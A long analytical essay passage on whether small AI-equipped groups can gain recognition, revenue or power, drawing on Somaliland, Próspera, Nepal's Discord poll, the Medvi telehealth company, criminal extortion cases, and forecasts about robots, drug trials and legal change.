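Lack of recognition has shut Somaliland out of much of the international financial system. It can't join the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, so it can't borrow from them as a member state does. Private investors could still put money in if they trusted the government to protect their assets. In 2016 the Dubai port company DP World agreed to invest up to $442 million in the port of Berbera. Somalia's parliament declared the deal void two years later, but Somalia didn't control Berbera, and DP World built the new terminal anyway.

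Somaliland has had less success with agreements between states. In January 2024 it announced a memorandum under which Ethiopia would recognize Somaliland in return for access to the sea. Somalia called this an attack on its sovereignty. Turkey mediated, and that December Ethiopia agreed to seek access under Somalia's authority instead. Several countries keep liaison offices in Somaliland, which let them do business there without taking a position on its status.

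On 26 December 2025, Israel became the first UN member to recognize Somaliland. Valente reports in *Somaliland's New Moment* that Somalia and Turkey called Israel's actions unlawful and that the African Union's Peace and Security Council demanded a reversal. In June 2026, Somaliland's president made his first visit to Israel since the recognition, seeking cooperation on security, farming and water, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Somaliland President Abdullahi visits Israel for first time since recognition*. Israel was still the only country that recognized Somaliland at that time, according to عبد الوهاب (2026) in *بعد استقبالها رئيس "صوماليلاند"... هل تفرض إسرائيل واقعا جديدا في القرن الأفريقي؟*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

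Recognition by one state makes an embassy possible but is not enough for membership in the United Nations. A new member needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where five states have a veto, and then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly.

Abdi, who favours independence, doubts that Israel recognised Somaliland to reward its elections. He thinks Israel more likely wanted a foothold near Yemen, from which the Houthi movement had been attacking Israel. The timing supports his view, since Somaliland had already been holding elections for more than twenty years. Governing millions of people well didn't bring Somaliland recognition for 34 years, so a few dozen people with excellent AI have little reason to expect it.

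### Próspera

Próspera began with a few founders and depended on a law that Honduras had struggled to pass. In 2011 the Honduran Congress created special development regions, and in October 2012 the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber struck them down. Two months later Congress removed four judges. *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, published by PeaceLink, a campaign site opposed to the zones, calls the removal a technical coup. Congress then amended the constitution and in September 2013 passed a law on zones for employment and economic development, known as ZEDEs. The Supreme Court upheld the new framework in 2014.

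The American entrepreneur Erick Brimen and his partners formed a company in Delaware in August 2017. By that December it had secured rights to 188 acres on the island of Roatán. It applied for a zone there that month and got its certificate the same day. The zone's charter provided for tax incentives, an arbitration centre as the default court, and its own police, prosecutors and prisons, according to *Honduras Próspera Inc. et al v. Republic of Honduras*, from the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states (ICSID).

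The company planned to earn money by developing land and charging residents a fee for government. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its main written argument in the dispute, says the company raised more than $166 million. Brimen says in El Heraldo's *Zede en Honduras* that the project had about 600 registered firms and 3,500 jobs at its peak.

Weber wrote that other institutions may use force only as far as the state permits. Próspera's right to have its own police and prisons was a permission of this kind, and Honduras withdrew it. Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after promising to abolish zones like Próspera, and in April 2022 Congress repealed the ZEDE law that allowed them. Congress also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but never held the second vote that such an amendment needs. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole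 framework had been unconstitutional from the beginning.

Each side accuses the other of packing the court. Opponents of the zones point to the four judges removed in 2012, and Honduras Próspera says Castro's government stacked the court that ruled in 2024. Both complaints are about procedure, which on Tyler's account determines legitimacy. If half the country thinks one party chose the court, its ruling will do little to persuade them.

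El Heraldo reports that the firms still operate there without the special regime that attracted them. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer, told the paper that nobody had expropriated their property and that they could continue under ordinary Honduran law. The company therefore still owns its land but no longer has the authority to govern it.

It was also unclear whether the zone's neighbours accepted it. In 2020 residents of Crawfish Rock, the village next to the zone, protested that nobody had properly consulted them. Honduras Próspera says that 40% of the village now depends on the project. Both claims may well be true, since people can depend on an employer without accepting it as a government. The company also cites a poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters named the zones as a main reason for their vote. The poll shows that other issues mattered more to these voters, but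 they may still have opposed the zones.

### What arbitration can and can't restore

Honduras Próspera took its case to ICSID in December 2022. It relies on a 2021 contract that promised stable rules until 2064 or for ten years after any repeal, whichever came first. To claim a longer guarantee, it cites a treaty in which Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stability, and argues that American investors are entitled to equally good treatment. Honduras replies that the contract doesn't bind the state. According to ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), it also argues that the company never set up the zone as the ZEDE law requires.

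The arbitrators have let the case go forward twice. In February 2025 they rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first, mainly because the trade agreement requires investors to give up local lawsuits before starting arbitration. In March 2026 they declined to consider further objections separately and will hear them together with the merits.

The company first claimed more than $10.7 billion and later reduced this to about $1.63 billion, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años*. The smaller sum is still about ten times what the company raised, and about $150 for every Honduran. An arbitration expert quoted in the article expects a decision in 2028 and says the company mainly wants permission to keep operating under its old rights. But the trade agreement lets Honduras pay damages instead of returning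 property, even if the arbitrators order its return, so the company could win its case and still not govern any territory.

A friendlier government hasn't restored the zone either. Nasry Asfura, whose party created the ZEDEs, became president in January 2026, and in August Honduras rejoined ICSID, which Castro had left. But in La Prensa's *PGR*, the official who handles such cases said that the state did not intend to settle for now. By September the state's lawyers had filed a complaint against two people connected with Próspera, and the company asked for talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

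### Nepal's interim prime minister

Nepal's protesters had no territory, contract or charter, but got their candidate into office within a week. On 4 September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms. Large protests followed on 8 September, and the police killed 19 people that day. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day, while crowds set fire to parliament and the Supreme Court.

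The protesters had nobody left who could speak for them, a problem the occupiers of Gezi Park had also faced. The protesters in Nepal used Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, where the youth organization Hami Nepal ran a server with more than 100,000 members. On 10 September, members debated candidates for hours and voted in online polls. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for her rulings against corruption, won the deciding poll with roughly half the votes. News reports put the total at about 7,700 votes, in a country of about 30 million people.

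The poll had no legal force, and anyone with an account could vote, including people abroad. The army, which was keeping order in the streets, met the protesters' representatives. President Ram Chandra Poudel then swore Karki in on 12 September and dissolved the lower house, with an election set for 5 March 2026. To appoint her, he had to read the constitution loosely, because it requires a prime minister to be a member of that house and bars former chief justices from most government posts.

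The online vote mattered because the president and the generals needed someone the protesters would accept, and it gave them a name. If they had preferred another candidate, the server's members could not have installed Karki themselves. Her reputation probably mattered a great deal too, since the president would have found it far harder to appoint a stranger with the same 3,800 votes.

The organizers needed a free chat service, a poll and people willing to debate all day. Some members may have asked chatbots about the candidates, but none of the steps that decided the outcome required AI. AI could make the method harder to repeat, because a general who suspects that many members of a server are fake has less reason to take the result seriously.

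### The network state

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former technology chief of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, thinks an online community can go much further than Nepal's. In *The Network State* (2022), he proposes that people with a shared purpose first organize online, then build an internal economy and buy pieces of land around the world. They would publish a running, verifiable count of their members, income and property. Once those numbers rivalled a small country's, some existing state would recognize the community, and others might follow. Srinivasan points out that more than half of the UN's members have fewer than 10 million people.

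His best precedent is bitcoin, which started with no official standing and became legal tender in El Salvador in 2021. AI strengthens the first half of his argument, because a small team could now run the services of a large community cheaply. But recognition by a single country can be weak. In January 2025 El Salvador stopped requiring businesses to accept bitcoin, to meet a condition of a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

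Somaliland is the hardest case for Srinivasan to explain, because it had people, land and a government in one place, and growth still didn't bring it recognition. A network state's scattered plots would stay under the laws of the surrounding countries, as Próspera's did. Unlike the residents of Crawfish Rock, a network state's members would all have chosen to join.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, likes the idea of new communities with their own rules but raised other objections in a 2022 essay. He thought Srinivasan gave founders too much authority and that network states might mainly serve the wealthy. He also doubted that the freedom to leave is enough to solve problems that cross borders.

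### Buying, renting or imposing recognition

Those who already have standing grant recognition, and they can sell it. In 2009, reportedly after asking Russia for $50 million in aid, the Pacific island state of Nauru recognized Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which had broken away from Georgia with Russian support. Tuvalu recognized both in 2011 and withdrew recognition three years later. Israel probably recognized Somaliland in exchange for a useful position on the Gulf of Aden. A small group rarely has anything a state wants enough to grant recognition in return, unless it has a great deal of money.

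Próspera relied on authority that Honduras granted in return for promised investment and jobs, and Honduras later ended the arrangement. The company may still receive a large payment under its contract.

A group can take control by force without gaining recognition. The Taliban have governed Afghanistan since 2021, but no country formally recognized their government until Russia did in July 2025. The United States also froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves.

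One objection is that taking power successfully brings legitimacy later. Many governments that people now accept began with a coup or a revolution, and states often end up dealing with whoever is in charge. The United States refused to recognize the Soviet government for 16 years but finally recognized it in 1933. On this view, a capable group should act first and then gain acceptance by governing well with the help of AI.

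The best-known examples are mostly groups that lasted, because few people remember the ones that didn't. Próspera's founders hoped that jobs and good services would win people over, and they may have been right that this would work within thirty years. But a group needs some way to survive until then. The Red Army protected the Soviet government in its early years. Próspera relied on a contract with Honduras, whose next Congress repealed the law behind it.

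## Case reports of very small organizations that grew large

Próspera's founders needed a state's permission to govern, but a company that only sells things can often pay to use the standing of other organizations. Matthew Gallagher, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, did this with Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. Medvi is the best-known candidate for the billion-dollar one-person company that Altman predicted.

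### How Medvi grew

Gallagher started Medvi from his house with $20,000, which paid for software and the first month of marketing. According to a New York Times profile reprinted by The Indian Express, he used more than a dozen AI tools to write code, make the website and ads, and answer customers. Medvi opened in September 2024 and won 300 customers in its first month. It had $401 million in sales in 2025. Its only employee besides Gallagher is his younger brother Elliot.

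The profile also reported that Medvi was on course for $1.8 billion in sales in 2026. The New York Times checked the company's revenue and profits against its financial records, but the 2026 figure is a projection. Medvi was taking in more than $3 million a day at the time, and it would need to average almost $5 million a day to reach $1.8 billion in a year.

Altman's prediction was about a company's value, not its sales. Medvi has never raised outside money, so no investor has put a value on it. Altman still told the newspaper that he seemed to have won a bet with other chief executives about when such a company would appear.

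Medvi also opened at a very good time. American pharmacies may compound (mix their own versions of) an approved drug under certain conditions, such as a shortage. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the shortages of the two main weight-loss drugs over in December 2024 and February 2025. Many sellers then switched to "personalized" versions with added ingredients such as vitamin B12. In April 2026 the FDA said these might still be illegal copies unless the prescriber documents why the patient needs the difference. Medvi's growth therefore depended partly on a legal opening that was already narrowing.

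### Who did the work

Gallagher did much of the work with AI, but other companies supplied the parts that required licences, and he replaced some of the AI with people as sales grew.

| Work | At first | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors, pharmacies, shipping, compliance | CareValidate and OpenLoop | CareValidate and OpenLoop |
| Software | Gallagher with AI tools | also two contract engineers |
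| Customer service | an AI chatbot and Gallagher's own phone | also call services from CareValidate and OpenLoop |
| Legal work | LegalZoom, an online legal service | a law firm |
| Accounting | AI tools | an accounting firm |
| Buying ads | Gallagher and outside marketers | also media agencies |

The chatbot sometimes invented prices, which Gallagher honoured. It also passed more than 1,000 calls to his phone. In March 2025 he changed something on the website and went for a hike. A media agency phoned to ask why there had been no orders for an hour, and he had to run home because nobody else could fix the site. He estimates this lost him about 200 customers.

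Medvi's rival Hims & Hers had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue in 2025, or about $1 million per employee. Medvi's revenue of $401 million was about $200 million for each brother. But this comparison counts Hims & Hers's own employees and leaves out the people at Medvi's suppliers who do the work it outsources.

Medvi's profits indicate roughly how much work it bought from other companies. Jurnalul's *Cum a ridicat un tip, fratele lui și 10 AI-uri, o companie* gives its net margin as 16.2%, nearly triple that of Hims & Hers. On sales of $401 million, that is a profit of about $65 million, so Medvi spent about $336 million on drugs, doctors, advertising and everything else. If Medvi had the same revenue per employee as Hims & Hers, it would have needed about 400 people. AI replaced some of them and suppliers employed others, but nobody has published how many people at CareValidate,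 OpenLoop and the pharmacies served Medvi's customers.

The margin is still good evidence for the rivalry view. If licensed doctors and pharmacies had been scarce, they could have raised their fees until Medvi kept almost nothing. Instead, they were willing to serve almost anyone who could bring in patients, including Medvi's competitors, so Medvi had to compete for customers.

Other marketers found many of those customers. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) describes court filings by The Offer, a Canadian company that Medvi paid for each customer it brought in. The Offer signed its contract in September 2024, the month Medvi opened, and claims to have generated tens of millions of dollars a month for Medvi. Medvi's sales averaged $33 million a month in 2025. The Offer was suing Medvi and had reason to stress its importance, but if its claim is even roughly right, this one supplier found a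 large share of Medvi's customers.

In August 2025 Remedy Meds, a competitor of Medvi, bought The Offer's business, including almost a year of data on Medvi's customers. Medvi then left about $1.06 million in invoices unpaid. Gallagher told the court under oath that Medvi had the money but chose not to pay. In March 2026 a judge allowed The Offer to secure its claim against Medvi's assets, and also against Gallagher's own because he had personally guaranteed the payments.

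### Fake doctors and a warning letter

Some of the marketing appears to have been deceptive. Futurism reported in May 2025 that Medvi's website showed before-and-after photographs of patients with AI-altered faces, and listed a doctor who said he had nothing to do with the company. Gallagher has admitted that the early photographs came from around the web with the faces changed. The New York Times profile said he had since replaced them with pictures of real customers, which Futurism disputes.

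On 3 April 2026, the day after the profile appeared, Buntz searched Meta's public ad library and found more than 5,000 active ads for "medvi". Many ran under the names of doctors who apparently don't exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that perhaps 30% of Medvi's advertising went through affiliates, outside marketers who earn a commission, and that Medvi tries to take down undisclosed AI doctors when it finds them. The number of active ads fell to about 2,800 after Business Insider raised the matter with him.

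The FDA had already sent Medvi a warning letter on 20 February. The agency objected to images suggesting that Medvi made the drugs itself, and to phrases such as "same active ingredient as Wegovy", which it said falsely implied FDA approval. It warned that it could seize products or seek a court order. The letter was one of 30 the FDA sent that day, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. In another, *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), the FDA also complained of false or misleading claims about compounded drugs.

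Medvi replied on 8 April that it had never received a letter from the FDA. It said the website in question, medvi.io, belonged to an affiliate and had outdated text, and that its own site was medvi.org. But the FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC". Futurism adds that medvi.io had earlier carried no affiliate notice and gave Medvi's own email address for enquiries. Medvi.org also showed similar Medvi-branded bottles at the time of the FDA's review, according to archived copies. Futurism asked Medvi who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site, but got no answer.

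*FDA Takes Aim At Drug Ads* (2026), which the law firm Polsinelli wrote a month before the letter, explains that the FDA's authority over most telehealth platforms is unclear because they neither make nor dispense drugs. Companies usually can't challenge a warning letter in court, because it isn't a final decision. By leaving other companies to make and dispense the drugs, Medvi may have avoided some regulation as well as some hiring.

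Medvi removed two doctors from its website on 10 April after Buntz asked them for comment. On 16 June the FDA sent 25 more letters to telehealth companies, according to Mondaq's *FDA Takes Aim At Misleading Online Claims For Compounded GLP-1 Drugs*. Keeler counted four federal lawsuits and one state lawsuit involving Medvi that spring. The plaintiff in one accuses Medvi of profiting from affiliates' spam and seeks $1,000 per email for at least 100,000 people. If each of them got one email and the plaintiff won in full, Medvi would owe at least $100 million, more than its 2025 profit.

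In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Darby Day, who bought weight-loss tablets through Medvi, sues OpenLoop and the pharmacy Triad Rx, but not Medvi. Buntz explains that the suit calls the tablets worthless because digestion destroys the drug before it reaches the blood. OpenLoop, which Axios (2026) describes as backed by venture capital, replies that websites like Medvi control what customers see and that independent clinicians decide what to prescribe. When several firms divide work that one firm could do, each can blame another if something goes wrong.

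Large companies in this market face legal trouble too, so Medvi's problems don't show that only tiny firms cut corners. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Hims & Hers on 29 July. *US FTC sues Hims & Hers for sending user health info* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the agency accuses the company of sharing health data with advertisers after promising privacy. The company denies wrongdoing and says the FTC ignored evidence from an investigation of nearly three years (Becker's Hospital Review, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over health data sharing, billing practices*). With 2,442 employees, though, Hims & Hers has more people than Medvi to answer an investigator's questions.

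### Instagram and WhatsApp

Small teams reached enormous audiences well before generative AI. Instagram had 13 employees and about 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in April 2012. WhatsApp had 55 employees and 450 million monthly users, or about eight million users per employee, when Facebook agreed to pay about $19 billion for it in February 2014.

These companies could stay small because their users took the photographs, wrote the messages and invited their friends. Users also paid for their own phones and internet connections, and Instagram rented its servers from Amazon. Neither company had to deliver physical goods or employ licensed professionals, so an extra million users required few extra staff.

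Instagram and WhatsApp had large audiences but little income. Instagram had no revenue when Facebook bought it, and WhatsApp took in about $10 million in 2013, or roughly two cents per user. Medvi, by contrast, took in about $1,600 per customer in 2025. Facebook already had the advertisers and sales staff to make money from a large audience, which is partly why the two apps were worth more to it than to their founders.

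The founders of Instagram and WhatsApp became very rich but lost control of their companies. All four had left Facebook by the end of 2018, and WhatsApp's Brian Acton later described conflicts over how to make money from the app's users. The FTC argued that Facebook had bought both companies to remove threats to its business. A federal judge ruled against the agency in November 2025, mainly because he found that Facebook's parent, Meta, doesn't have a monopoly today.

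The messaging service Telegram reached a huge audience with a small staff and without being sold, but its owner, Pavel Durov, couldn't protect himself from a state. Durov said in 2024 that Telegram had about 30 engineers and 900 million users. French police arrested him that August as part of an investigation into crime on the service. A month later, Telegram said it would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request.

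### The companies nobody profiles

Reporters write about Medvi because it is unusual, and they seldom write about founders who spent $20,000 on the same tools and got 12 customers. Suppose ten tiny companies become famous. Their stories would look the same whether 50 people had tried, making the odds of success one in five, or a million had, making them one in 100,000.

Success stories are also a poor guide to what caused the success. Gallagher's previous company, which sold wristwatches, had 60 employees and never made a profit, and he thinks the staff slowed him down. But he also switched from watches to drugs that millions of people wanted. If the failed companies used AI as heavily as Medvi, AI doesn't explain why Medvi succeeded.

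According to Keeler, the lawsuit against OpenLoop names Medvi and twelve other online shops, and alleges that they all sold the same product through the same system. Comparing the shops' sales figures would be more informative than another profile of Gallagher. If most of the other shops also grew fast, the rented system and the demand for the drugs probably explain much of Medvi's growth. If only Medvi grew fast, its marketing probably mattered more.

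### One extortionist and 17 victims

People who ignore the law can skip licences and compliance. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic concluded that AI had let one person do what used to take a team. It banned the accounts but didn't say whether any victim had paid.

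Most victims of such threats don't pay. Coveware, a company that helps victims negotiate, found that 23% of its cases in the third quarter of 2025 ended in payment. The share was 19% when criminals had stolen data without locking the victim's systems. At that rate, about three of the 17 would pay. A victim who pays has to trust the criminal not to publish the data anyway, so an extortionist needs a reputation for keeping promises, which a newcomer lacks.

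Thieves who steal bank passwords still have trouble getting the money out. In *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argue that thieves have far more stolen passwords than they can use. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer, so thieves need people called mules to receive the money and pass it on in a form that can't be reversed. If a thief has only ten mules, and each can handle one transfer before the bank notices, 100,000 passwords earn the thief no more than 1,000 would. Using AI to steal more passwords therefore wouldn't help without more mules.

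Illegal sellers also depend on a few institutions. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. A handful of banks handled the card payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, counterfeit goods and software they studied. Those banks could hurt the trade more by refusing its payments than anyone could by blocking individual emails.

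Stolen cryptocurrency is hard to spend, even though nobody can reverse the payment. In 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex, and his wife, Heather Morgan, helped him launder the money. More than five years later, in early 2022, American investigators seized about 94,000 of the bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion. Most of what he stole had never left his wallet, perhaps partly because he was waiting for a higher price.

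Criminals can pay others to launder money or carry out part of an attack, but no court will enforce the deal. In March 2024 a hacker complained that the ransomware gang ALPHV had kept the hacker's share of a $22 million payment, apparently from the health company Change Healthcare. The Offer, by contrast, could take its claim of about $1 million against Medvi to court.

Known criminal cases probably include too many failures, while business profiles include too many successes. Anthropic could report on the extortionist only because it noticed the activity on its own models, and prosecutors can describe only the thieves they find. Someone who used an open model, collected a few ransoms and spent the money slowly might never be noticed by either. The criminal cases are therefore better evidence of where criminals get stuck than of how often they do.

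## Forecasts of which constraints could weaken, and how soon

The AI-run shop in San Francisco needs assistants because its agent can't restock a shelf, but good enough robots would remove that need. Medvi needs doctors because American law requires a prescription, so it would still need them even with such robots unless the law changed. A constraint is transitional if AI, robots or changes in law will probably remove it, and durable if it stays in place as AI improves.

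Three questions help to tell the two apart:

- Is the constraint a shortage of labour or skill, which machines may fill?
- Is it a delay set by physics, biology or construction?
- Does it depend on a decision that other people are free to refuse?

| Constraint | Labour or skill? | Delay? | Others free to refuse? | What would remove it | Who could block that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
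| Capital | partly | partly | yes | costs low enough to pay from early sales | lenders, investors, owners who won't sell |
| Physical work | yes | partly | partly | cheap and reliable robots | robot makers, safety regulators |
| Licences | partly | partly | yes | a law that drops the requirement or lets AI meet it | legislators, regulators, licensed professions |
| Liability | partly | partly | yes | affordable insurance for AI's mistakes | insurers, clients who reject the cover |
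| Trust | partly | yes | yes | a long record, or quick tests of quality | customers, lenders, platforms |
| Headcount | no | no | yes | rules that count something other than people | voters, legislators, courts |
| Force | yes | partly | yes | autonomous weapons loyal to the group | soldiers, arms suppliers, other states |
| Legitimacy | no | yes | yes | years of decisions that people accept as fair | the people the group wants to govern |

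Other people's decisions matter in every row, but a refusal only stops a group if nobody else can say yes. A regulator can stop a group that needs its particular approval, whereas a group turned down by one insurer can try another. Trying another insurer is less likely to help if they have all adopted the same exclusion form.

### Robots in 2026

Physical work is the constraint machines are most likely to remove. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) counted 19,100. It also cites a forecast of 60,000 shipments for all of 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030, which implies annual growth of about 70%.

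Few of these robots work in factories yet. By Counterpoint Research's figures, over 60% went to entertainment, data collection and research, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Factories and warehouses got about 4,000 in total. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, perhaps because it counts robots that companies rent out for shows as commercial.

Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average cost of humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, or about $23,000. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* cites a study that puts the cost of factory systems higher, at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna (roughly $105,000 to $235,000), and forecasts a price of about $60,000 by the end of the decade.

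In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs quotes Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey, who says that only about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots buys the machine. Most of the rest goes to systems that keep people safe around it.

This makes a large difference to how soon a robot pays for itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. With Kelkar's ratio, the total cost would be $150,000. If the robot also worked at half a person's speed, it would save $15 an hour and need 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, to pay for itself. Kelkar's ratio reflects heavy, fast machines, so lighter humanoids might avoid some of the safety costs.

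Humanoid robots can realistically work at about half human speed for now. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech says its robots are 30–50% as productive as a human worker and is aiming for 80% by 2027, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese car-parts factory where 15 robots load parts into machines. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15 seconds.

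The factory's robots succeed more than 98% of the time. At a 2% failure rate, a robot that handles 96 parts an hour would still fail about twice an hour, and 15 such robots would fail nearly 30 times an hour. If somebody has to fix each failure, the factory still needs people nearby. The robots have also run for only about 1,000 hours in a year, or less than three hours a day, far from the nonstop work in Binder's example. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a robot loaded 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, but Centrum.cz notes that it did a single task in a space prepared for it.

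Forecasts of when robots will do harder work differ by years. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of a robotics laboratory in California, told Hindustan Times that in less than two years a robot would be able to assemble copies of itself. City News Service expects humanoids to need at least eight years before they can do tasks such as wiring, welding and painting in car factories. Assembling a robot also involves wiring, so the two forecasts are unlikely to both be right. Car makers' plans are closer to the slower forecast. Centrum.cz reports that Hyundai plans to put humanoids to work from 2028, while Renault wants ten in operation by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later.

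Past forecasts suggest that analysts' shipment figures are more reliable than companies' promises. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the bank Morgan Stanley expected Chinese humanoid sales of about 28,000 for the year. That forecast now looks low, because Chinese makers shipped about 18,500 in the first half alone, by TechNode's count. In March 2025, Elon Musk told Tesla's staff that the company hoped to build about 5,000 humanoids that year, but it shipped roughly 150, according to South China Morning Post's *China's Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025* (2026). UBTech aimed to produce 10,000 in 2026 but delivered only about 1,000 in the first half.

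### Drug trials and power connections

In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized the vaccine on 18 December, after a main trial with about 30,000 volunteers. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days. Governments saved far more time by paying for factories before trial results were available, and companies saved time by overlapping stages normally run one after another.

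AI has shortened the work before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and the molecule for a lung drug, and says it had a candidate in about 18 months. But the first people took the drug in late 2021, and the results of a trial with 71 patients appeared only in June 2025. Each patient took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, a period that faster computers can't shorten.

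AI could also help by choosing drugs that fail less often. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80–90% of molecules discovered with AI had passed the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety. Only about 40% passed the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, close to the industry's usual rate. The sample was small, especially for the second stage. A better success rate would mean fewer trials for each approved drug, which would help a group of ten people who can afford only one trial. Each trial would still take as long as before.

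Connecting a power plant to the grid also involves both analysis and waiting. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years after requesting a grid connection, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008. Grid operators spend part of that time studying whether a new plant would overload the lines. Software from the company Pearl Street reproduced in ten days a study that had taken one operator nearly two years. If every project saved that much time, about three years of the wait would remain, because developers would still need transformers, permits and construction crews.

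Money and a tolerance for legal risk can shorten a building project more than AI has so far. Musk's company xAI says it put 100,000 AI chips into operation in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The county granted a permit for some of the turbines only in July 2025, after a long dispute about whether xAI had needed one from the start. A ten-person group without xAI's money would have had to wait for the grid.

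### How quickly laws give way

Mathematicians worked out digital signatures in the 1970s. Utah passed the first law on them in 1995, and in 2000 Congress gave electronic signatures the same general legal standing as handwritten ones. Once companies wanted to make contracts online, the law took about five years to adapt. Almost everyone gained from the change, so few had a reason to block it.

The law has changed more slowly where a mistake is hard to correct. Congress left wills out of the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers electronic signatures, and by 2025 only a minority of states had accepted electronic wills. A legal change can also lapse. England let people witness wills by video during the pandemic, but that permission ended in January 2024.

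Electronic signatures are a better precedent for AI that does paperwork than for AI with legal standing. The US E-SIGN Act already lets software form a contract if the law attributes the software's action to the person bound by the contract. The act changed how people sign contracts but did not let software be a party to one, as legal standing for AI would.

Public opinion doesn't favour legal personhood for AI. In 2021 Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter published a survey of 1,061 American adults about AI that can feel pleasure or pain. Only about a third would give such AI legal personhood or the right to sue in at least some cases. That was the lowest share for any group in the survey, including animals and corporations. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed, but the states that have legislated on the question since then have mostly denied AI personhood.

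A small group loses little from this because it can own a company. It would gain more if states stopped requiring a licensed human for particular tasks, and Utah's prescription pilot is an early indicator of whether they will. If Utah makes its temporary waiver permanent and other states copy it, the licence constraint on routine medicine could weaken within a few years. Whole professions will probably take more than five years, because doctors and lawyers have more to lose from such changes than anyone had from electronic signatures.

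### Proof of personhood

Some constraints are becoming tighter. When AI made grant applications easier to write, the NIH limited how many each researcher could submit. Websites may respond to fake users by asking for proof of personhood, which is evidence that a real and distinct human is behind an account. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, proposed a credential much like Drago and Laine's anonymous tokens. A government or another trusted body would give each person at most one, and two websites couldn't compare records to learn that the same person uses both.

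Personhood credentials, which would limit each person to one account on a site, rely on AI being unable to show up in person or break modern encryption, neither of which it can do yet. They would leave some small groups weaker than they were before AI. Ten people who run 5,000 accounts on a forum that requires only an email address would have ten accounts if the forum required credentials. Borrowing another 4,990 credentials from strangers at $30 each would cost about $150,000, and any of the lenders might tell a journalist.

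Issuers of the credentials would gain power. A government could refuse one to a dissident, which is why Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers. But if five issuers each gave a person one credential, and a website allowed one account per credential, ten people could have 50 accounts there.

Regulators may slow the spread of tools that verify each user is a different person. World, a project Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to check that nobody signs up twice. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data, and in 2025 a court in Kenya ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. Faking a headcount could therefore become harder in some countries well before others.

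### Fast industry or slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect constraints outside AI to weaken slowly. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe a long series of stages between a new capability and its effects on society. Developers have to turn a model into a useful product, individuals have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to change. Each stage can only go so fast, and better AI doesn't remove most of these limits. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of the delay are widely known. In a presentation for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades.

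Self-driving cars are their best example. Engineers could improve the software only by testing it on roads, where mistakes can kill people, so each round of testing had to be small and the process took over two decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. On this view, the software took so long to develop because it needed far more experience than a person does, and future AI may need much less.

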